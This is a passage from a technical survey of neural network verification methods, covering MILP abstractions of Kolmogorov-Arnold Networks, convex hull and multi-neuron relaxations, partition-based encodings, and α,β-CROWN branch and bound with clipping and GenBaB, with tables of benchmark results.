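The design follows a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold, which states that every continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain can be built from sums and functions of one variable. In the standard version, each φ combines a fixed smooth curve with a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces whose coefficients are learned in training (Karia, Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025, *Deterministic Global Optimization over trained Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*).

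Schwartz and colleagues tested 13 KANs with 20 to 22,272 parameters. Most had learned mathematical formulas. One predicts knee angles from the sensor data of prosthesis wearers, and another forecasts the weather from a week of hourly measurements. The table shows the width of the computed output range for seven of the 13 networks when inputs are within 0.01 of zero and each function has five pieces on average.

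| Network | Learned functions | Interval propagation | MILP, equal shares | MILP, optimised shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessel function | 1 | 1.046 | 1.046 | 1.046 |
| Product of two inputs (fxy) | 6 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| Spherical harmonic | 14 | 3.722 | 3.722 | 2.573 |
| Heat equation | 15 | 1.852 | 1.852 | 1.814 |
| Exponential with four inputs | 26 | 6.485 | 5.705 | 5.373 |
| Prosthetic | 452 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.792 |
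| Weather | 2,784 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.511 |

Optimised shares gave a narrower range than equal shares on ten of the 13 networks. The range shrank by 29% for the weather network, from 0.715 to 0.511, and by 31% for the spherical harmonic network. On the product and prosthetic networks, equal shares gave the narrower range, by 3% and 6%, and even interval propagation did better than optimised shares. When the inputs could vary by 0.1, optimised shares again gave narrower ranges on the same ten networks and wider ones on the same two. Schwartz and colleagues trained each network only once, so the smaller differences might reverse if the networks were retrained.

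More surprisingly, the equal-share MILP narrowed the range from interval propagation by more than 1% on only two of the 13 networks, even though it has about five binary variables per function. One reason is that in the Bessel network and two others, every value feeds only one function, so interval propagation has no dependencies to lose. Abstraction error probably explains much of the rest. The Bessel network approximates J₀(20v), which stays between 0.99 and 1 when v is within 0.01 of zero, yet the computed range is more than 1 wide. Nearly all of that width must come from approximating a rapidly oscillating curve with five straight pieces.

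The matching figures also suggest that interval propagation used the same pieces and error terms as the equal-share MILP. If so, the gain on the weather network may come mainly from smaller error terms, which would help interval propagation too. Running interval propagation with the optimised pieces would show how much the binary variables contribute, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

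A larger budget did not always help. Schwartz and colleagues raised the average from two to seven pieces per function on the four largest networks, with inputs allowed to vary by 5. The ranges generally narrowed with optimised shares, but often showed no consistent narrowing with equal shares. The optimal weighted error can't rise with the budget, because the old allocation is still permitted, but the MILP bound may loosen.

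The two allocations produce MILPs with the same number of binary variables, and neither MILP was consistently faster to solve. On three of the four largest networks, computing the abstraction took negligible time compared with solving the MILP. The network with 6,656 learned functions has 53,248 parameters and predicts voltages and power flows in an electricity grid. On this network, the solver timed out with either allocation on all but the smallest budgets.

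The February version reported narrower ranges than those obtained with a fixed number of pieces per function in 59 of 65 cases, but the average range was no more than 5% narrower on any task. It also compared KANs with ordinary networks trained to similar accuracy. The ordinary network had the narrower range in 45 of the 65 cases, but the results varied widely. For a formula with 100 inputs, the KAN's computed range was 0.84 wide, while Gurobi's range for the ordinary network was 888 wide. For the weather forecast, the KAN's range was 7.08 wide and took 745 seconds to compute, while the ordinary network's was 2.63 wide and took 7 seconds. The two kinds of network compute different functions, so their true ranges may differ too.

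In another test from that version, Schwartz and colleagues placed two copies of a KAN side by side and changed one input by 0.01. They report upper limits of 8.6 °C on the resulting change in the weather network's forecast and 23.8° on the change in the predicted knee angle. Part of each figure may be abstraction error, because the copies have separate error terms and the MILP therefore allows their outputs to differ even when their inputs are identical.

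### Why worst-case sensitivities may mislead

The knapsack solution minimizes the weighted sum of errors, not the output range that the solver computes. The sum is calculated as if every function had its largest error at once, every later function had its steepest slope, and no errors canceled.

In the three-neuron example, suppose a query keeps C's input in a region where its slope is at most 0.1. A's sensitivity then falls from 4 to 0.2. For this query, the allocation 4, 1, 4 gives a bound of 0.42, while 2, 3, 4 gives 0.255. A network can also carry A's error to the output along two paths with weights 1 and −1. The two effects cancel, but A's sensitivity is 2 because it sums the absolute values of the weights, so the knapsack may assign A segments that don't reduce the output error.

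Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their sensitivities describe the worst case, and argue that their relative sizes matter more than their absolute sizes. Doubling every sensitivity would leave the allocation unchanged, but some sensitivities may be overestimated more than others. The sensitivity of a function in an early layer accumulates an overestimate from every later layer, so the knapsack optimization could assign too many pieces to early layers.

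This could explain the losses on the product and prosthetic networks, although the results show no simple pattern. The prosthetic network has three layers of functions, but so does the spherical-harmonic network, which gained the most. Computing the slopes between each query's own pre-activation bounds would give better weights, but the verifier would have to solve the knapsack problem again for every query.

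### KAN methods without straight pieces

Other methods avoid the abstraction error by working with the learned curves themselves. Karia and colleagues encode each spline exactly, using a binary variable to select its current polynomial piece and quadratic constraints to compute its value. The result is a mixed-integer nonlinear program, which is usually harder to solve than an MILP. They used the solver SCIP to find the minimum output of each of 86 small KANs, and it finished about 60% of them within two hours. It solved 22 of the 23 networks with two inputs but only three of the 19 with ten. For one function of three variables, the solving time rose from 36 seconds with two hidden neurons to 5,038 seconds with five, and with six it exceeded the two-hour limit.

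Li, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Convexification of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks with Polynomial Functional Forms*, use no binary variables at all. They assume that every learned function is a polynomial and compute its exact convex envelope:

1. Find the intervals on which the polynomial is convex.
2. Connect each interval to the next with a line that touches the curve in both and stays below it there.
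3. If a line is no steeper than the one to its left, drop the interval between them and connect its two neighbours directly.

The remaining lines and stretches of curve form the envelope. This extends the tie-point construction for sigmoid and tanh to curves with any number of bends. Finding the polynomial's roots is the slowest step, but it doesn't depend on the bounds, so a verifier can recompute the envelope with little extra computation whenever the bounds tighten.

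On random networks with six hidden layers of six neurons, the resulting bound was typically within about 10% of the true minimum. For the largest networks, the general-purpose solver BARON produced a finite bound from its first relaxation in only 16% of cases, while the envelopes always produced one. The networks were untrained and small enough for SCIP to find the exact minimum, so the 10% figure may not hold for a network like the weather forecaster.

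In *Training and Verifying robust Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Heiderich, Schumacher and Huber propose a verifier that uses algebraic geometry to exploit the polynomial pieces of the splines. They also estimate local bounds on the network's slope from the splines and use these estimates to train KANs to resist attacks.

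## Tighter bounds from joint relaxations and from branching

An extra segment tightens only the relation between one neuron's pre-activation and output. A verifier can relax several inputs or several neurons jointly without adding binary variables. It can also split a neuron's range outside the MILP and bound each part by fast propagation on a GPU. Some of the best results from 2025 combine joint relaxation with splitting.

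### The convex hull over all inputs of a neuron

For the network that computes the larger of two numbers, ReLU(v₁ − v₂) + v₂, the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 because it relates the ReLU's output y only to the difference v₁ − v₂. But both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so two more inequalities hold:

- y ≤ v₁, because v₂ is at least 0
- y ≤ 1 − v₂, because v₁ is at most 1

The second inequality gives y + v₂ ≤ 1 without any binary variable, and 1 is the true maximum of y + v₂. The triangle's upper side, y ≤ (v₁ − v₂ + 1)/2, is the average of the two inequalities, so it is weaker than the pair.

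*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the same loss with y = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1.5). At the input (1, 0) the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows values up to 0.25. The convex hull over both inputs has the upper bounds y ≤ 0.5v₁ and y ≤ 0.5v₂, and the second allows only 0 at that input. The volume falls from 0.23 for the triangle to 0.15 for the hull.

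*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives the complete list of such inequalities for a neuron ReLU(w·v + c) whose inputs range over a box. An input's "low end" is the end of its range that makes the pre-activation smaller, and its "high end" is the other end.

1. Start with every input at its high end.
2. Move inputs to their low ends one at a time, as long as the pre-activation stays at or above zero. Let I be the set of moved inputs and ℓ the pre-activation that remains.
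3. Let h be an input whose move would make the pre-activation negative.
4. The resulting inequality is y ≤ Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − lowᵢ) + ℓ·(v_h − low_h)/(high_h − low_h), where the sum runs over I.

Different choices of I and h give different inequalities, and a neuron with ten inputs can have 1,260 of them. The verifier needs only the one that the current LP solution violates most. To find it, the verifier moves the inputs in order of how close they are to their low ends in that solution, closest first. In the first example, the LP's optimum is v₁ = v₂ = 1. The weight on v₂ is negative, so 1 is its low end and it moves first, which produces y ≤ 1 − v₂. The search takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

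The gain is largest for neurons with many inputs. If a neuron adds up an even number n of inputs between −1 and 1, and the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the triangle allows an output of n/2, while the hull allows only the correct value, 0.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* tests the inequalities both as replacements for the upper line in DeepPoly, a standard propagation method, and as additions to the triangle LP. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust and the average time per image. The last row counts the correctly classified images for which an attack found no counterexample.

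| Method | MNIST 6×100 | MNIST 9×200 | MNIST ConvBig | CIFAR-10 ConvSmall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (6 s) | 652 (7 s) | 359 (3 s) |
| DeepPoly with hull inequalities | 279 (9 s) | 392 (57 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle LP | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| LP with hull inequalities | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
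| No counterexample found | 842 | 911 | 831 | 482 |

On the 9×200 network, propagation with hull inequalities verified 85 more images than the triangle LP in about a fiftieth of the time. No choice of slopes could have achieved this, because methods that relax each activation separately cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle LP. The exception is ConvBig, which was trained in a way that made it easier to verify. Its triangle relaxations were already fairly tight, so solving the LP to optimality helped more than adding hull inequalities. On the fully connected networks, every method left hundreds of images undecided.

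Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, extend the hull to sigmoid and tanh. They first rescale the inputs to [0, 1] and flip some of them so that every weight is positive. Let t be the tie point of the curve's upper envelope over the whole pre-activation interval. The upper boundary at an input v then depends on three cases:

- If the pre-activation at v is at least t, the boundary is the curve itself.
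- Otherwise, stretch v away from the origin until its largest coordinate equals 1. If the pre-activation there is at least t, the boundary is the envelope's usual straight line.
- If it is still below t, fix that coordinate at 1, compute the boundary for the remaining inputs, and interpolate linearly back to the origin.

Only the last case improves on the ordinary envelope. For sigmoid(10v₁ + 5v₂ − 10), the true output at (1, 0) is 0.5. The ordinary envelope allows values up to 0.74 at that point, while the hull over both inputs allows only up to 0.5. The recursion is practical for wide layers because it computes at most one ordinary envelope per input. The paper contains the theorem but no verification experiments.

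### Grouping inputs in an exact encoding

The same hull can strengthen an exact MILP. Anderson and colleagues keep one binary variable per ReLU and add violated hull inequalities during the search. This reduced Gurobi's solving time on digit classifiers by orders of magnitude. The hull also has a compact description that gives every neuron its own copy of all its inputs, but for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, these copies raise the number of continuous variables from 984 to 89,384.

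Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues, in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, propose a compromise between the ordinary four-constraint encoding and the convex hull. They divide a neuron's inputs into N groups and give each group one extra variable, which holds the part of the group's weighted sum that belongs to the neuron's active state. The rest of the sum belongs to the inactive state. The encoding is equivalent to the four-constraint one when all inputs share a group, and it gives the hull when each input has its own.

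The example ReLU(v₁ − v₂) at v₁ = v₂ = 1 shows why more groups help. Suppose the relaxed binary variable is 0.5. With one group, the LP can split the total of 0 into an active part of 0.5 and an inactive part of −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.5. With two groups, each part of v₁ can be at most 0.5, so v₁ = 1 must split evenly, and so must −v₂ = −1. The active parts are then 0.5 and −0.5, and the output is 0.

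Tsay and colleagues compared the encodings on three kinds of problem with a one-hour time limit. In an attack problem, the goal is to find the worst image within a limit on the total change over all pixels. In a verification problem, the limit applies to each pixel separately, and the solver stops once the sign of the result is certain. In a smallest-change problem, the goal is to find the smallest total change that makes the second most likely label as likely as the correct one. The table gives the number of problems solved and the average time on those that all three encodings solved.

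| Problem | One group | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, MNIST 2×100, total change 5 | 38 (1,587 s) | 59 (588 s) | 48 (1,085 s) |
| Attack, CIFAR-10 2×100, total change 5 | 62 (1,982 s) | 69 (1,083 s) | 85 (753 s) |
| Verification, MNIST CNN1, change 0.075 | 30 (633 s) | 52 (140 s) | 42 (282 s) |
| Verification, CIFAR-10 CNN2, change 0.010 | 40 (744 s) | 72 (176 s) | 35 (1,041 s) |
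| Smallest change, MNIST 2×50 | 52 (675 s) | 93 (151 s) | 89 (167 s) |

Splitting the inputs into two groups beat the ordinary encoding in all five rows. Four groups did best in one row and worst in another, because they make the LP tighter but also slower to solve at every node. Tsay and colleagues put inputs with similar weights in the same group, so that large weights do not dominate small ones in the group's bounds. The choice of groups matters, since random groups solved fewer problems than a single group once the bounds had been tightened by optimisation.

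They also added hull inequalities to the ordinary encoding during the search, as Anderson and colleagues do. Even at the best frequency for adding them, this encoding solved fewer problems than the grouped encodings. Two groups are therefore a sensible default for an exact MILP on a small network.

### Relaxing several neurons at once

The hull over a neuron's inputs does not capture relations between neurons in the same layer. In the earlier example, where u and v both compute ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, each neuron has a single input, so its triangle is already the hull and the LP range for u − v stays at [−0.5, 0.5]. A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the triples (x, u, v) jointly. Every triple the network can produce satisfies u = v, so their convex hull does too, and the computed range for u − v is [0, 0].

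The cost grows quickly with the number of neurons in a group, and even unlimited computation would not always give the exact answer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove this with a network whose inputs v₁ and v₂ range over [−1, 1]. Its first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−v₁ − 1.5v₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−v₁ + 1.5v₂ − 0.5),

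and its later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

1. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2v₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If one of them is zero, the other can be as large as 2.
2. The smallest output is therefore 1.
3. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both reachable, so every convex set around the first layer's outputs contains their midpoint, (1, 1).
4. At (1, 1) the later layers output 0. A relaxation that treats one layer at a time cannot exclude this point afterwards, so its lower bound is at most 0.

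In other networks of this kind, the error can be arbitrarily large. The result still holds if the relaxation covers any fixed number of consecutive layers, and it also holds for sigmoid and tanh activations.

Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version, with a polynomial number of extra neurons, for which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact. Single-neuron relaxations have no such guarantee. Dividing the input set into convex pieces also makes the bounds exact, and multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones, which is a theoretical reason to combine joint relaxation with branching.

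A verifier must choose which neurons to treat jointly. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* selects only two or three neurons from one layer, using a score adapted from a branching rule. It then bounds sums and differences of their relaxation errors. Two neurons have four such combinations, three have 20 and four would have 72. For each combination, the method computes a bound for every pattern of active and inactive neurons and keeps the weakest, so the resulting inequality holds in every case. It then solves LPs with these inequalities to tighten the bounds of the other neurons.

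The method runs once, before the verifier Marabou starts its search. The test compared it with DeepPoly and with a version that builds joint inequalities for nearly all unstable neurons. The table shows how many robustness questions Marabou settled within 235 minutes.

| Activations | Questions | DeepPoly | Two or three neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
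| Including smooth functions | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |

The partial method settled 99 more questions than DeepPoly, and 65 of these come from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons. On a network with multiplications and softmax, the version with nearly all neurons settled all 36 questions and the partial version settled 29, but their average times were 6,485 and 54 seconds. Joint inequalities for more neurons can therefore still help when the network is small and long running times are acceptable. All three versions ran inside Marabou on two processor cores, so the test does not show how the method compares with GPU verifiers.

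### How α,β-CROWN splits a ReLU

α,β-CROWN, which also won the 2025 verification competition, runs branch and bound without an MILP solver. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe the loop, which tries to prove that an output is always positive:

1. Bound every neuron, and then the output, by linear propagation.
2. If the output's lower bound isn't positive, pick an unstable ReLU and create two subproblems, one with x ≤ 0 and one with x ≥ 0. The ReLU is linear in each.
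3. Compute a new lower bound on the output in both subproblems.
4. Discard every subproblem with a positive bound and return the others to the pool. The proof is complete when the pool is empty.

The α in the name stands for the adjustable slopes of the lines around each unstable ReLU, and the β for multipliers that enforce the splits. Without these multipliers, propagation still covers the whole input box, including inputs for which x has the wrong sign.

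For example, let x = v₁ − v₂ with both inputs in [0, 1], and let the output be x − ReLU(x), which is never above 0. In the subproblem x ≤ 0, the output becomes v₁ − v₂, and its maximum over the whole box is 1. The verifier instead maximises v₁ − v₂ − β(v₁ − v₂), with β ≥ 0. The added term is never negative where x ≤ 0, so the result is a sound upper bound for every such β. The maximum over the box is |1 − β|, and gradient descent can find the best value, β = 1, which gives the correct bound of 0. In the polygon encoding, the constraint that confines x to the chosen segment has the same effect.

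A GPU can carry out these steps for many subproblems at once. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof about a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor that took 1.1 billion subproblems and 22 hours, or about 14,000 subproblems per second. That proof split the input ranges instead of the neurons, but the bounding works the same way.

To reach such speeds, α,β-CROWN normally computes the hidden neurons' bounds once and reuses them for the entire search. Recomputing them can take ten seconds per subproblem for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, but reusing them means that loose bounds in early layers weaken the bounds for every subproblem. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by using each split as a constraint on the inputs. If a subproblem requires v₁ + v₂ − 1.5 ≥ 0 and both inputs lie in [0, 1], each input must be at least 0.5.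 Their relaxed clipping method shrinks each input's range to [0.5, 1] and re-evaluates the stored linear expressions of all neurons over the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds instead of ten.

Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to the bounds of selected neurons. A neuron that computes v₁ + v₂ gets a lower bound of 1 from the smaller box, but 1.5 from the constraint. With one constraint, the verifier computes the bound by optimising a single multiplier, which it can do exactly by sorting. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi needed 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations.

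Zhou and colleagues tested clipping with and without BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN that adds inequalities relating several neurons. The table shows the number of properties proved, and its last column gives an upper limit on how many are true.

| Benchmark | No additions | Clipping | BICCOS | Both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
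| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

The combination did best on all four benchmarks, so better neuron bounds and joint inequalities evidently correct partly different weaknesses. However, fewer subproblems do not always take less time to solve. On a set of control problems, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the time by only 27%. On another benchmark, it halved the number but nearly doubled the time.

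### Where to split a smooth curve

The natural place to split a ReLU's input interval is at zero, but a smooth function has no such point, and the midpoint of its interval [a, b] can be a poor choice. GenBaB, which was developed by Shi and colleagues and is now part of α,β-CROWN, picks the point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on [a, p] and [p, b].

For tanh on [0, 4], the lower line on each part is the chord, and the upper line with the smallest area is the tangent at the part's midpoint. The areas are:

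| Split | Area on the left | Area on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.86 |
| At the midpoint, 2 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| At 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The curve is almost flat beyond 2, so splitting at the midpoint leaves nearly all the error on the left. Searching for the best split point during verification would take too long. GenBaB therefore computes it in advance for a grid of possible bounds a and b, stores the results in a table, and looks up the closest entry when it splits a neuron. It needs only one table per network.

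Some values feed several non-linear operations. In an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, the cell state enters both a tanh and a multiplication, for example. GenBaB adds up the areas for all operations that use the value, because one split tightens all of them. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates the new output bound for each candidate from linear expressions it has already computed, without rerunning the whole propagation.

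In the main result, GenBaB raised the share of proved instances from 4% to 60% on a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations. Sine is a favourable case for branching because a wide interval can contain several waves, and a single pair of lines around them discards nearly all information about the curve. Shi and colleagues report that the improvement is largest for such strongly non-linear functions. Vision transformers, which combine several kinds of non-linear operation, are harder to verify. With GenBaB's branching, α,β-CROWN proved 59% of the instances in a 2024 benchmark, and clipping raised this to 61% while halving the average time to 11 seconds.

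As with the lines around a sigmoid, a small area does not guarantee a tight output bound, and a table computed in advance cannot reflect the weights of later layers.

### One split compared with a second segment

Splitting a neuron's interval [a, b] at p creates the sub-intervals [a, p] and [p, b]. Adding a second segment with its breakpoint at p creates the same sub-intervals, and an MILP solver gets the same two cases when it branches on the segment's binary variable, although the surrounding search is different.

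An MILP contains all its breakpoints from the start. With four segments at each of 20 neurons, the encoding has 80 polygons, even if only a few of the breakpoints affect the answer. A branching verifier makes a cut only in the subproblem where it is needed, and can cut the same neuron again wherever the error is still large. Even when an MILP for a sigmoid network is solved to its exact optimum, the result may not decide whether the property holds, because the polygons are too loose. The verifier must then build a new MILP with more segments.

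The MILP has the advantage in bounding, because at each node its solver finds the best bound that all the polygons' sides allow together. Ordinary propagation cannot pass the convex relaxation barrier within a subproblem, so it usually needs more subproblems to reach the same conclusion, but it processes each one much faster.

GPU verifiers are also easier to parallelize than MILP solvers. Tsay and colleagues note that running an MILP solver's branch and bound in parallel is difficult and may bring limited benefits. The small problems solved to tighten hidden neurons' bounds are an exception.

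α,β-CROWN suits robustness tests because it discards a subproblem as soon as its bound has the required sign. To compute an output range, it would have to repeat the search with different thresholds, whereas an MILP solver returns a bound on the maximum directly.

Branching on a GPU therefore works better on large networks whose initial bounds are already fairly tight, and on strongly curved activations that need several cuts in places that are hard to predict. MILPs work better when loose bounds in the early layers are the main obstacle and the network is small enough for thousands of solver calls, as Hybrid MILP's results against α,β-CROWN showed.

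That advantage may be shrinking. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, Zhou and colleagues increased the share of images proved robust from 47% to 51.5% by adding clipping and BICCOS. Attacks showed that at most 65% could be robust, so the undecided share fell from 18% to 13.5%. Hybrid MILP had left 11% undecided on the same network, although on a different sample of images.
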